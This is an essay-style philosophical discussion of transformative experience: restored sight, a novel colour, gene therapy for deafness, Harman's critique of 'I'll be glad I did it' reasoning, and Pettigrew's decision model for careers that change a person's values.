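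That verdict is the impression of visitors, and S.B. had other troubles. He had been ill and in a lot of pain, and his wife thought that cruelty they had both suffered years before had contributed to his decline. But Gregory and Wallace also found similar crises in much older records. In one account from 1777, a newly sighted young woman complained to her father that she had been more at ease when she was blind. He assured her that the feeling would pass once she was used to seeing, and she replied that if it didn't, she would rather be blind again. The surgeon Beer, who operated around the end of the eighteenth century, described patients who became gloomy and withdrawn soon after gaining sight. He suspected that injured pride was partly to blame, since they suddenly found themselves behind everyone else their age.

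### From touch to sight

In 1688, William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person blind from birth who suddenly gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. S.B.'s case couldn't settle the question because he had seven weeks of practice before anyone tested him. Project Prakash, which finds and treats blind children in India, provided a better test.

Five children aged 8 to 17, all blind from birth, took part. Before treatment, they could tell light from dark but could not make out shapes. Within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye, researchers gave each child a simple block to feel or look at and then asked the child to pick it out from a pair. The test used 20 pairs of blocks, all large enough to see with the children's blurry new vision.

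- Felt first, then chosen by touch: 98 per cent correct
- Seen first, then chosen by sight: 92 per cent correct
- Felt first, then chosen by sight: 58 per cent correct, where guessing would give 50

The children could tell the blocks apart by touch and by sight, but they couldn't match what they felt to what they saw. They gained this ability quickly. Researchers retested three of them with new blocks and no training in between, one only five days after the first test. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* puts their score on the retest at about 80 per cent.

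The samples of five and three children are small, but the high scores within each sense rule out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the children couldn't see well enough. The children weren't asked what they had imagined before surgery, but a child who can't match the block she has just felt to the one in front of her probably hadn't pictured it accurately the week before. This supports Paul's claim that a person's existing knowledge may not tell her what a new experience will be like. It also suggests that a short trial can teach some things but not others. A week of sight would have taught May a lot about shapes, but not that he would still struggle to recognize faces thirteen years later.

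### A colour outside normal vision

A recent experiment with a new colour is closer to Mary's situation, because the people who saw the colour had normal vision and some already knew the science.

The eye has three kinds of colour-detecting cone cell, called L, M and S because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. The M cones' range overlaps with the others, so any natural light that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) tried to excite M cones alone by aiming a laser at individual cells. They mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones by type in each volunteer's retina, tracked the eye's constant tiny movements, and fired about 100,000 pulses a second at the M cones. They estimated that only a third of the light that cones absorbed went into the intended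 cell. Even so, the volunteers saw a small square of an extraordinarily intense blue-green, which the team named "olo".

Five people saw olo. Three were coauthors, and the other two belonged to a participating laboratory but didn't know the purpose of the study. To test their reports that the colour was new, the researchers asked them to adjust a second colour until it matched olo. Even the purest single-wavelength teal was too pale, and the volunteers had to dilute olo with white light to get a match, which places olo outside the normal range of colours. In control trials, the researchers deliberately aimed the laser two cones away from each target, and the volunteers saw the laser's ordinary colour instead. The five made 222 colour matches, covering olo and other colours made the same way.

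They called olo "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". All rated its saturation at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the purest ordinary teal. From this, a reader can tell roughly where olo sits among the colours and predict that it would stand out on a grey wall, but still doesn't know how it looks. Austin Roorda, one of the team, says in the Daily Dot's *Scientists discover new color olo* that no article or monitor can convey it. In Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Say They've Discovered a New Color*, his colleague Ren Ng compares seeing olo to seeing red for the first time after only ever seeing pale pink. That gives some idea of how big the difference is, but only to people who have already seen red.

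Ng knew which cells the laser would excite, and he had guessed that olo would be the "greenest green you never saw", as he told PsyPost in *Scientists create a new color never before seen by human eyes*. He was surprised to see blue-green. Ng may just have lacked some fact about how the brain combines the signals, so his wrong guess doesn't prove that science could never predict a hue. But someone with that fact might have named the right hue and still not known what it was like to see it.

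Some vision scientists think the excitement is overdone. John Barbur told reporters that olo is only a more saturated green. John Mollon, in Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), calls it a supersaturated teal and suspects that people could get a similar effect by looking at blue-green light after adapting the eye to the complementary colour. If they are right, olo is a smaller step than Mary's first sight of red, because everyone with normal vision already knows similar colours. That makes it a promising case for philosophers who think people can imagine experiences they have not had.

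### Building up from nearby experiences

In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2020) argues that far fewer experiences are impossible to imagine than Paul supposes. Skilled imaginers start from an experience they have had and build towards one they haven't, a method she calls scaffolding. In her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, most people can imagine babysitting for the first time, and someone with a good enough imagination can scale that up by degrees until it approximates being a parent. On this view, imagining a transformative experience is the same kind of task as imagining an ordinary one, only harder.

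Olo seems well suited to scaffolding. A person could picture a pale teal, then a rich one, then the richest she has ever seen, and then one richer still. Ng's mistake doesn't count heavily against this, because he started from green and might have come close if he had started from the right colour. But he couldn't find out that his starting point was wrong until he saw olo, and anyone else who builds up an image of something nobody has experienced would have the same problem. Scaffolding works best when other people have already had the experience and can correct the result.

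Arpaly, in *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination*, also blames the imagination, but she is less hopeful about it. She argues that people's imaginations are very limited, especially about other people's lives and their own possible futures, and that people trust them even against good evidence. Often people fail to imagine something correctly because a detail hasn't occurred to them. Few have considered, for example, that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Overconfidence does more damage, as when a family won't believe a depressed relative because they can't imagine feeling that way themselves.

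Arpaly's diagnosis fits S.B. better than Paul's does. S.B. seems to have suffered most because his workmates mocked him and his achievements no longer impressed anyone, including himself. A person who has never seen could understand that. Beer had described the same injured pride more than a century earlier, but sight is so easy to imagine as a pure gift that people probably overlooked the warning. May's difficulty with faces is different, because a blind person could accept every warning about it and still not know what it is like to look at a face and see only its parts.

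### The yellow grape

Zimmerman and Ullman developed a computer model of how a person might estimate something unfamiliar from its category, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses alongside these replies. Their example is a man at a street market who finds a yellow, grape-like object he has never seen before and wonders whether to eat it. The model works as follows:

1. It describes each food by its shape, colour and taste. Taste is a list of five yes-or-no entries, for sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami.
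2. It arranges foods in a tree that runs from food in general, to categories such as fruit, to kinds such as grapes, to particular items. Items on the same branch tend to resemble one another, more closely in shape and taste than in colour.
3. When a new item appears, it uses the visible properties to work out which branch the item belongs on. It can also open a new branch at any level.
4. It predicts the hidden property, taste, from the other items on that branch.
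5. It adds up how much the person likes each of the predicted tastes.

In the simulation, the man has eaten only green grapes and green broccoli. The yellow object matches neither in colour, but it is shaped like a grape, and shape is a better guide to taste than colour. So the model predicts that it will taste much like a green grape and be about as enjoyable.

Suppose he values sweetness at 6, sourness at −1 and bitterness at −5 (the numbers are invented). A sweet and slightly sour grape is then worth 5 to him, and bitter broccoli is worth −5. If the new thing's shape makes him 90 per cent sure that it tastes like a grape and 10 per cent sure that it tastes like broccoli, its expected value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4. If he had no idea which it resembled and split his confidence evenly, its expected value would be 0.

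The encyclopedia presents this as evidence of how people reason, which seems to overstate the grape result. That result comes from a simulation in which the researchers set by hand how much each property varies within a branch. It does show that the man's reasoning is coherent. The model can also add a bonus or a penalty for novelty, so a curious person might try durian because it opens up a new category. That bonus resembles Paul's revelation, except that it can vary with how new the thing is.

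### A sense with no neighbours

Each of these replies starts from something familiar, so a wholly new sense is the hardest test for them. Such senses are less common than they seem. The standard example is bat sonar, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Unlimited imagination* asks whether people can't *imagine* anything like a bat's experience just because they can't *have* it. S.B. could detect houses and doors from the echoes of his own footsteps, so at least some people have a related experience to imagine from.

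A better test would be a sense of magnetic fields that felt nothing like touch, sound or sight. It is hard to say what the first step in Kind's method would be. Arpaly's explanation doesn't fit well either, because the person hasn't overlooked a detail that someone could point out to her. The grape model can still place the new experience, but only near the top of the tree, on the branch for senses in general. That branch includes both birdsong and toothache, so a prediction based on it is too loose to settle much. Zimmerman and Ullman admit that their model would not work well for a choice to trade one sense for another.

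They suggest that someone in this position could still reason from how she has changed in the past. If she has often come to like things she once found strange, she has some reason for optimism. This is weak evidence, though, because the earlier changes all involved senses she already had.

New sensory equipment does not always bring new experience. Some women carry genes that give them a fourth kind of cone, which in principle could let them distinguish far more colours than other people. According to *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, most of them don't, probably because the brain never learns to use the extra signal. If someone proposed a world whose inhabitants would have a new sense, a reviewer could reasonably ask for evidence that they would perceive anything with it.

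### What can be foreseen

Gene therapy for achromatopsia shows how much a patient can learn beforehand. In this inherited condition, the cones don't work properly, and many patients see little or no colour, so they are closer to Mary than May was. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* reviews a trial with 23 participants, 11 of them adults. Six showed a positive response in colour vision. Eleven of the 20 assessed for discomfort in bright light improved, and 21 of 23 scored better on questionnaires about vision and quality of life.

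A patient considering the treatment could estimate her chance of some gain in colour vision at roughly one in four, and weigh that against the known risk of inflammation. At least 15 people reported a better life without a positive colour result. People tend to overrate a treatment in questionnaires when they had hoped it would work, so the figure of 21 out of 23 reporting a better life is probably too high. But if the benefit is real, most of it came from something other than the new colours an outsider would imagine first.

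May, too, could largely have foreseen the skills, costs, effort and risks. Most earlier patients had recognised colours easily but struggled to interpret objects and faces, so he could have expected years of work with an uneven result. But he could not have known how it would feel to see a slope rushing towards him.

How much sight would matter to him was harder to predict than what skills he would gain. This was a different problem from predicting how sight would feel, because the answer depended partly on the rest of his life. May had a successful career that didn't rely on seeing, while S.B. had a labourer's job and took pride in how well he managed without sight. This difference may explain why May coped and S.B. didn't, but two cases aren't enough to establish it. A person can answer questions about their work, friends and sources of pride without knowing what seeing is like, and considering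 those questions might have helped S.B. more than trying to imagine sight.

Knowing exactly how much one will enjoy the result doesn't always settle the choice either. Zimmerman and Ullman asked online volunteers to imagine choosing between five minutes of petting a puppy and five minutes of mild electric shocks. In one group, 71 per cent said they would press a button that made petting the puppy even more enjoyable. In a second group, only 48 per cent said they would press a button that made them enjoy the shocks more than the puppy, although it too would give them more pleasure than they would otherwise get.

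The volunteers rated the puppy at about 70 and the shocks at about −65. If the button raised the rating of the shocks to 90, a person who gave her present tastes more than about 13 per cent of the weight, and her altered tastes the rest, should refuse to press it. The exact figure means little, because the choice was imaginary and the effects lasted five minutes. But about half of the second group still refused, even though they already knew how much they would enjoy the shocks.

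## Treating a deaf child and the test of later approval

S.B. and Mike May decided for themselves whether to have eye surgery, but when a baby is born deaf, the parents decide whether to treat the deafness. Most of these parents are hearing people who know few deaf adults. Their choice will shape the tastes by which the child later judges it. Elizabeth Harman argues that even a correct prediction of how they and the child will feel in twenty years may be no guide to what the parents should do, though many parents would try to decide that way.

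### What treatment can do

The standard treatment for severe deafness is a cochlear implant. Surgeons place electrodes in the inner ear that bypass the damaged cells and stimulate the auditory nerve directly. According to *Treating Hearing Loss*, more than a million people have received implants since the 1980s. Implants generally let people understand speech well in a quiet room. But users struggle in noisy places, pitch and sound quality are poor, and the results are unsatisfactory in nearly 20 per cent of patients.

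Parents in the United States now have an alternative for children with one rare form of deafness. Children with two faulty copies of a gene called OTOF have an intact inner ear but can't make a protein that its sensory cells need to pass signals to the nerve. On 23 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration approved Otarmeni, which uses viruses to carry a working copy of the gene into the ear. Surgeons give one dose per ear. One hospital had treated two children with the approved product by late August, according to WVBO-FM's *Children’s Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026).

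Regeneron, which makes the therapy, reports results for 20 participants in *Otarmeni™ (lunsotogene parvec-cwha) Approved by FDA as First and Only Gene Therapy* (2026). They were aged 10 months to 16 years, and all were profoundly deaf before treatment. After 24 weeks, 16 could hear sounds of 70 decibels or quieter. A child who reaches that level typically doesn't need an implant, but ordinary conversation is about 60 decibels, so a child who hears nothing quieter than 70 could still miss most speech without a hearing aid. Five of the 12 participants followed for 48 weeks had normal hearing and could hear whispers.

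A larger trial in China tested a different OTOF therapy on 42 people aged 10 months to 32 years. *Comorbid Auditory and Visual Dysfunction* reports that 38 of them recovered some hearing. Mass General Brigham's *Hearing Restoration From Gene Therapy for Inherited Deafness Lasts Years* adds that the researchers followed participants for up to two and a half years and that younger children gained most. Two of the three adults improved, but less than the children did. Neither trial had an untreated control group, but this kind of deafness doesn't go away by itself, so the treatments almost certainly caused the gains.

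It is much less clear what the gains will mean for a child's life. The FDA granted accelerated approval and may require evidence that the hearing lasts and improves speech and quality of life. *Preservation of Distortion Product Otoacoustic Emission After Cochlear Implantation in Children* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the benefits of early implants are well established, while the long-term effects of gene therapy on speech and language are not. Doctors may need to repeat the treatment if it wears off. *Sound effects* reports that patients have tolerated a second dose in the same ear, but *Restoration, Not Bypass* treats repeat dosing as an open question.

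Only about 50 babies a year in the United States have OTOF deafness, so an implant remains the only treatment available to most families, though that may change. Jensen (2026), in *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*, describes how a rival company dropped its own OTOF treatment to work on deafness caused by GJB2, a gene responsible for many more cases. The French regulator has since authorised a trial, and The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial* (2026) gives a target of early 2027 for treating the first patients.

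Parents who wait until the child can choose still make part of the decision, because a child who can't hear speech in the early years may have lasting difficulty with spoken language. The order of treatments also matters. An ear that has had gene therapy can still receive an implant later, but the FDA's approval of the gene therapy excludes any ear that already has an implant.

### A language and a way of life

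Many Deaf people reject the assumption that the child needs a cure. Two weeks after the approval, the National Association of the Deaf's *Standing Our Ground* (2026) described Deaf people as a linguistic and cultural minority whose community is rooted in American Sign Language. The association accepts gene therapy for life-threatening illness but opposes using it to change whether someone can hear. It blames the difficulties of Deaf life on barriers to access rather than on biology, and would rather the money went to education, employment and accessibility.

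One of the association's complaints is that hearing parents tend to learn about deafness from doctors. It wants them also to learn about sign languages and Deaf communities before they decide, which parents on either side of the question could accept.

Another complaint concerns people outside the family. Smithsonian Magazine's *The FDA Approves the First-Ever Gene Therapy for Deafness* quotes Teresa Blankmeyer Burke, a bioethicist at Gallaudet University, which teaches deaf and hard-of-hearing students. She says that a signing community needs a critical mass of people to survive. Fifty births a year won't determine whether it does, but treatments for more common kinds of deafness could. Parents can regard the decline of a language as a real loss without concluding that their own baby has a duty to the community to stay deaf.

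Deaf people also disagree with one another about treatment. The day after the approval, a think tank at Gallaudet University said that Deaf life has value whether or not a technology exists to change it. It also said that some Deaf families might find the therapy a meaningful option while others would feel grief, and that both responses are legitimate.

A family can combine the two ways of life to some extent, because a child with an implant can still learn to sign. But a child who gets by with speech will probably spend less time with people who depend on signing and is likely to grow into a different adult, and Harman's argument depends on that difference.

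### Glad either way

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, turns out to be deaf. Doctors offer an implant. The parents have deaf friends who value the lives they have had and don't wish that anyone had cured them as babies, and the friends' own parents don't wish it either. So Stevie's parents predict, correctly, that if they decline he will become a happy deaf man whose character and friendships owe a lot to his deafness. They will love him as he is and won't want him to have been someone very different. They then reason as follows:

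1. If we don't cure our baby's deafness, we'll be glad we made that choice.
2. Therefore, we shouldn't cure it.

People often reason like this, and it often works. Harman once had to decide whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day that she had worked, and concluded that she should. If her reasoning was good, it is hard to say what is wrong with the parents' reasoning.

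It is sometimes easy to see why later approval fails to justify a choice. If a drug would lead someone to make terrible choices and feel delighted with them, her delight would be no reason to take it. An explorer might come home with misleading evidence that the trip was worth the expense. Stevie's parents are in neither position, because they will fully understand what happened and it is reasonable to love one's son as he is.

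But they would also be glad if they chose the implant. They would then have a hearing son with other friends and interests, and they would love *him* as he is. The same reasoning supports both declining the implant and accepting it, so expecting to be glad can't show them which choice is better.

Harman also rejects the argument that both choices are reasonable because the parents will be happy with either. She gives the case of a fourteen-year-old who is deciding whether to conceive now or wait until her twenties. The girl would love whichever child she had, so she would be glad either way. It would still be unreasonable to conceive now, because her life will go so much better if she waits.

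People also shouldn't pick an option just because it would make them *more* glad. Harman describes a mother of four who is just about coping. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, but once he existed she couldn't bear the thought of being without him. If she stops at four, she will be only mildly glad, as people are of a prudent decision. People feel more strongly about a child they love than about a prudent decision, whether or not having the child was wise.

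### Why future desires are not like future beliefs

Harman traces the parents' mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should have a preference now if she reasonably expects that she will later have it, that it will be reasonable, and that she will then be no worse at knowing the facts or judging what is valuable.

A parallel principle about beliefs is much more plausible. If Stevie's parents know that a test result due tomorrow will make them, reasonably, 90 per cent confident that OTOF caused his deafness, they should be 90 per cent confident today. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the cause of Stevie's deafness won't change overnight, so the parents can treat themselves tomorrow as better-informed experts on the same question.

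Preferences have no such fixed target, because what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves. In twenty years the parents will love a particular deaf man, including the character he has developed. This will give them a good reason to prefer that things went as they did, even if they accept that he would have had a better life with an implant. They can predict now that they will have this reason, but they can't act on it yet, because the man they will love doesn't exist yet. The same preference can therefore be reasonable afterwards and unreasonable beforehand.

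A natural objection is that love has clouded the parents' judgement, since they prefer this outcome while admitting that another would have been better in every way they should care about. Harman thinks that loving someone can make such a preference reasonable. Rejecting that view doesn't make the parents' reasoning sound, because an unreasonable later preference is even less of a guide to what they should do today.

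Harman believes that deafness significantly limits a person's life and that the parents should choose the implant. The Deaf organisations would dispute both claims. But her objection to Reflection for Desires relies only on the weaker claim that the parents are not *required* to prefer leaving Stevie deaf.

She applies the same diagnosis to an argument from deaf adults, which she thinks drives much of the campaign against treating babies. A deaf woman may be glad that nobody cured her, believe that her preference is reasonable, see nothing special about her case, and conclude that nobody should cure any baby. Her gladness is reasonable because deafness has helped to make her who she is, but it hasn't yet shaped a newborn. Parents who choose treatment therefore needn't think that she is wrong to be glad, or wish she were different. Likewise, a grown man's gladness about his implant doesn't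 show that his parents chose well, since it may come from attachment to the person the implant helped to make.

Harman still treats later gladness as ordinary evidence, but evidence that certain facts can defeat, including love for someone the choice produced and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Neither fact applied to her evening's work, where the value of finishing the paper explained both why she should stay in and why she would be glad. Stevie's parents can see in advance that their own gladness will come from loving him. If Stevie grows up glad to be deaf, that may be because he can't identify with the hearing man he would have been. In her 2015 paper on motherhood, Harman discusses a similar worry about asking parents whether to have children, since they may mistake being glad that their children exist for evidence that having them was the better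 choice.

### Ratings from inside and outside

A parent's love for a child doesn't explain why disabled people rate their own lives much higher than other people expect. In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), Gerhart and colleagues asked 233 emergency-care workers to imagine having a severe spinal injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, compared with 92 per cent of a group who had such injuries. Seventeen per cent of the workers expected their quality of life to be average or better, while 86 per cent of the injured group said theirs was.

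The simplest explanation is that the workers were judging something they didn't understand. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that we should take disabled people's testimony at face value, and that disability makes people different from most others but doesn't by itself make them worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that society readily offers disabled people the role of "brave inspiration" but not that of a person thriving in an unconventional body. Outsiders may therefore lack both the experience and the idea they need to picture a good disabled life.

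The other explanation is that the injured people's standards have shifted. A person forms an adaptive preference by adjusting her desires to fit her circumstances, as the fox in the fable does when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers and economists worry about such preferences because they can make deprivation look acceptable. If a girl whose village has no school says she never wanted to read, few people would take this as proof that the village doesn't need a school.

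Barnes objected to this treatment of disability in her 2009 paper *Disability and Adaptive Preference*. Calling a deaf woman's contentment adaptive in the worrying sense assumes that being deaf is the worse option, which is the point in dispute. The same reasoning would allow a hostile majority to dismiss gay people who say they are glad to be gay. Barnes is right that nobody should dismiss testimony merely because it is surprising. But her reply doesn't show that standards haven't shifted, and some evidence suggests that they do shift.

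In *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues found that people who had had a colostomy reversed placed a lower value on life with one than current patients did. Since former patients know what living with a colostomy is like, this suggests that outsiders' ignorance isn't the whole explanation. Either the former patients had forgotten how well they coped, or the current ones had adjusted their standards to what they had, or both.

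Adjustment also has limits. In *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being* (2007), Richard Lucas used large German and British surveys that followed the same people year after year. Among those who became disabled, reported well-being fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterwards. So the outsiders in Gerhart's study were right to expect a loss, though they greatly overestimated it.

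None of these figures applies directly to Stevie. People with spinal injuries or colostomies could compare their lives with earlier ones, which many missed, whereas someone deaf from birth has lost nothing she remembers. Her contentment is therefore less likely to be resignation, but she can't compare deafness with hearing from experience, and neither can hearing people.

### One preference, two verdicts

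In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for that person from another, which would let us accept part of both readings.

Suppose a deaf woman of thirty has a life among signing friends that is worth 8 to her, on an invented scale. If she became hearing now, she would lose much of what she cares about, and her life would be worth only 4, so her preference for remaining deaf serves her well. Suppose also that, if she had been treated as a baby, she would have grown up with different tastes and a hearing life worth 9. Going untreated was then slightly worse for the baby, even though the preference it led to is good for the woman.

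If the hearing life would have been worth 7 instead, the deaf path was better for the baby as well. Terlazzo's argument doesn't settle which figure is right. It does explain how someone could consistently oppose pressing treatment on deaf adults and favour offering it to babies. It also shows which comparison the parents need, which is between the 8 and the 9 or the 7. The woman can't supply it just by saying that she is content, because the other number belongs to a life with tastes she never acquired. (An adult choosing a career has a related problem, except that she already has preferences of her own to set against the later ones.)

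### When later approval is good evidence

Approval counts in favour of a choice only if people would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose that 95 per cent of parents are glad after choosing well and 90 per cent are glad after choosing badly. Someone who thinks it 50 per cent likely that a couple chose well should raise that to only about 51 per cent on learning that the couple are glad.

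Chance that they chose well, given that they are glad: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

Chance that they chose well, given that they are not: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 33%

On these figures, regret is much more informative than approval, because it is twice as common after a bad choice as after a good one. If only 40 per cent of people were glad after choosing badly, approval would raise the chance that the choice was good to about 70 per cent. Anything that makes people less likely to approve of a bad choice makes their approval more useful as evidence.

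Remembering deafness should help people compare it with hearing. A baby treated at ten months will remember nothing of being deaf, but the adults in the Chinese trial had lived without hearing for many years. Implant users can also take off the external part and be deaf for an afternoon. But that isn't the same as growing up deaf, with a deaf person's skills and friends, and the colostomy study suggests that people who have lived through both states may still judge one by the standards of the other.

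People must also be free to say that the choice was a mistake. A deaf woman who wishes she had been treated may worry about hurting her Deaf friends, and a man who wishes he had been left untreated may worry about hurting his parents. Anonymous surveys reduce this pressure. What people do can reveal more than what they say, and an implant user who stops wearing the device has made his dissent fairly clear. Someone whose gene therapy worked can't show dissent this way because he can't switch off his hearing.

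Attachment is harder to remove, because nobody would want parents to stop loving their son. A researcher might get around it by asking what the parents would advise another couple with a deaf newborn, instead of whether they are glad they did it. The first parents don't yet love the person that baby might become, so they can recommend the other choice without wishing their own son were a different person. Their answer could still reflect loyalty to what they did, but this question is closer to the one Stevie's parents are asking.

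The best judges would also be people whose tastes the chooser did not help form. Stevie can't meet this condition, because his parents' decision will shape him either way. The problem gets worse when a law changes the people whose later approval is supposed to justify it, or when a planner can choose its own judges. Stevie's parents can at least consult adults from other families, including deaf signers, contented implant users and people who gave up their implants. These adults have been shaped by their own lives, but not by this couple's choice. If people with such different histories agreed, it would be hard to attribute their agreement to attachment.

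The parents should pay particular attention to whether treated and untreated adults have different rates of regret. If many untreated adults wished they had been treated, and hardly any treated adults wished they hadn't, the parents would have some evidence for treatment. It wouldn't be conclusive, and Harman leaves open whether a person could reasonably regret a choice that was for the best. Researchers can already collect this evidence for implants, because many children who received them in the 1990s are now adults. They will have to wait for evidence on gene therapy, because the children treated as babies are still too young to say whether they would have chosen it.

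## Choosing a career that will change your values

Stevie had no preferences about hearing when his parents chose for him, but an adult choosing a career already has preferences, and the job she takes may replace some of them. Even if she knew what each job was like and how it would change her, she would still have to decide whether to use her current ratings or those she would have after ten years in the job.

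### Aneri's two offers

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job suits her well and wouldn't change her values. It leaves her some freedom, although she would mostly follow rules written by committees. Police work offers very little freedom, and she would find it frustrating with her present values. But people often come to value what their work requires, and Aneri expects that police training would make her value conformity more. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now.

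Pettigrew treats Aneri as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Her present self decides for the group, as follows:

1. For each option, list the ways her life might go, including how her values would develop.
2. For each of those lives, record how much each self in it values that life, using the same scale throughout.
3. Give each self a weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and add up the weighted ratings.
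4. Use these totals as the utilities in an ordinary expected utility calculation, and choose the option with the highest score.

For an option *a*, with possible lives *s* and selves numbered 1 to *n*, the score is:

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* given *a*) × (*α*₁*U*₁ + *α*₂*U*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ)

Each *U* is one self's rating of that life, and each *α* is that self's weight. The probabilities come from Aneri's present beliefs alone, because Pettigrew thinks these should already reflect what her earlier selves learned. He averages only her values over time because, as Harman also argued, preferences lack the fixed target that beliefs have.

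In Pettigrew's example, Aneri now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joined the police, she would come to rate police work at 10. If she gives weight *w* to her present self, the rest to her future self and none to her past selves, police work scores 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if *w* is below 5/7.

As an officer she would rate conservation at only 1, but that rating isn't counted, because she wouldn't be working in conservation in the life where she held it. Pettigrew explains why with a choice between two novels. A reader knows he will be glad he read whichever one he picks, so that gladness can't help him choose. After reading the bleak novel, he would rate it at, say, 2 and the cheerful one at 1. After reading the cheerful novel, he would rate it at 8 and the bleak one at 4. If he has no preference beforehand, he should read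 the cheerful one, because he would then rate the novel he had read at 8 rather than 2.

The threshold of 5/7 makes police work look more attractive than it does in Pettigrew's story. If police work will suit the changed Aneri only very slightly better than conservation suits her now, her later rating should be nearer 5.5 than 10. She should then join the police only if her present self has less than a fifth of the weight.

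Aneri also can't be sure that her values will change. Pettigrew cites a 2014 paper by Anat Bardi and colleagues as evidence that police training itself changes recruits, but the paper gives weaker support than he suggests. Recruits' values already fitted police work early in their training, and the researchers found clearer signs of change in people who had moved from Poland to Britain, whose lives had changed more. Like a prospective parent, Aneri can deal with this uncertainty by assigning a probability to the change. If her present and future selves have equal weight and her rating would otherwise stay at 3, the chance that it rises to 10 must be above about 57 per cent for police work to be the better choice.

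Suppose instead that each job would change how much she values it. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 7. Police training would raise her rating of police work to 9, while years of committee meetings would lower her rating of conservation to 6.

Police: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

Conservation: 7*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + *w*

Police work scores higher if *w* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. With equal weights on the two selves, conservation scores higher, by 6.5 to 6.

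That result depends on treating all her later life as one self. If she has 40 working years ahead and counts each year as a separate self with equal weight, her present self gets only 1/41 of the total weight, and police work scores higher, about 8.9 to 6. To bring her present self back up to 3/7, she would have to give this year as much weight as 30 later years combined. Pettigrew acknowledges that people usually choose careers when most of their selves are still to come, so whoever sets the weights has to decide whether to count those later years as one self or many.

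### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality places hardly any limits on the weights. He suggests that a person could reasonably set them using considerations based on Derek Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. Aneri might give less weight to a distant self who will share few of her memories and beliefs, and more to one who will share her values.

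Someone choosing a career might also give some weight to her past values, although many philosophers think she shouldn't. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees and gives the example of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise, and studied hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks after she loses interest in music and decides to study physics, some friends ask her to join their band. Pettigrew thinks her earlier wish to be a musician should carry some weight in her decision.

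Suppose she rates physics at 8 and the band at 4, while her past self rated physics at 3 and the band at 9. If we leave her future selves aside, the band wins only if her past self gets more than 40 per cent of the weight. That seems a lot to give an ambition she has lost, but Pettigrew claims only that it is reasonable to give the past some weight, since her place to study physics depended on work her earlier selves did for music. He compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother made sacrifices for her education and hoped she would go to university. Few people would criticise Roshni for letting that hope decide a close choice.

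Unlike Blandine, Roshni's grandmother never gave up her hope. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's past selves never gave up theirs either. They stopped existing while they still wanted to be musicians, and a later self wants something else. This reply works only if selves really are like members of a group, which is one of the most disputed parts of his theory.

### Putting two selves on one scale

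All these calculations depend on Aneri's 9 as an officer and her 3 today being on the same scale. Suppose the changed Aneri gives bigger numbers to the same value, so that her 9 equals 4.5 on her present scale, while the 6 for conservation needs no conversion. Police work now scores 4.5 − 1.5*w* and conservation still scores 6 + *w*, so conservation scores higher whatever the weight.

The problem arises from how decision theorists measure utility. They set a person's worst outcome at, say, 0 and her best at 10. If she is indifferent between a job and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the job gets 7.5. But the 0 and the 10 are arbitrary, and 0 and 100 would represent her preferences equally well. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units, and averaging readings from both scales without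 converting them would give a meaningless result.

Pettigrew shows that two shared reference points are enough to convert later ratings into present ones. Suppose Aneri values two outcomes exactly as much after training as before, but rates them at 2 and 6 now and at 4 and 12 afterwards. The later figures are twice the present ones, so a later 9 is worth 4.5 today. One reference point wouldn't be enough, because if she knew only that a later 4 matches a present 2, she could convert the 9 by halving it to get 4.5 or by subtracting 2 to get 7. With a value of 7, police work would win whenever *w* was below a fifth.

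Suitable reference points are hard to find. One suggestion is to set each person's worst possible outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying ways for his life to go. Each new horror becomes his 0 and raises the other outcomes on his scale, so he would come to value a lemon ice cream more just by imagining worse tortures.

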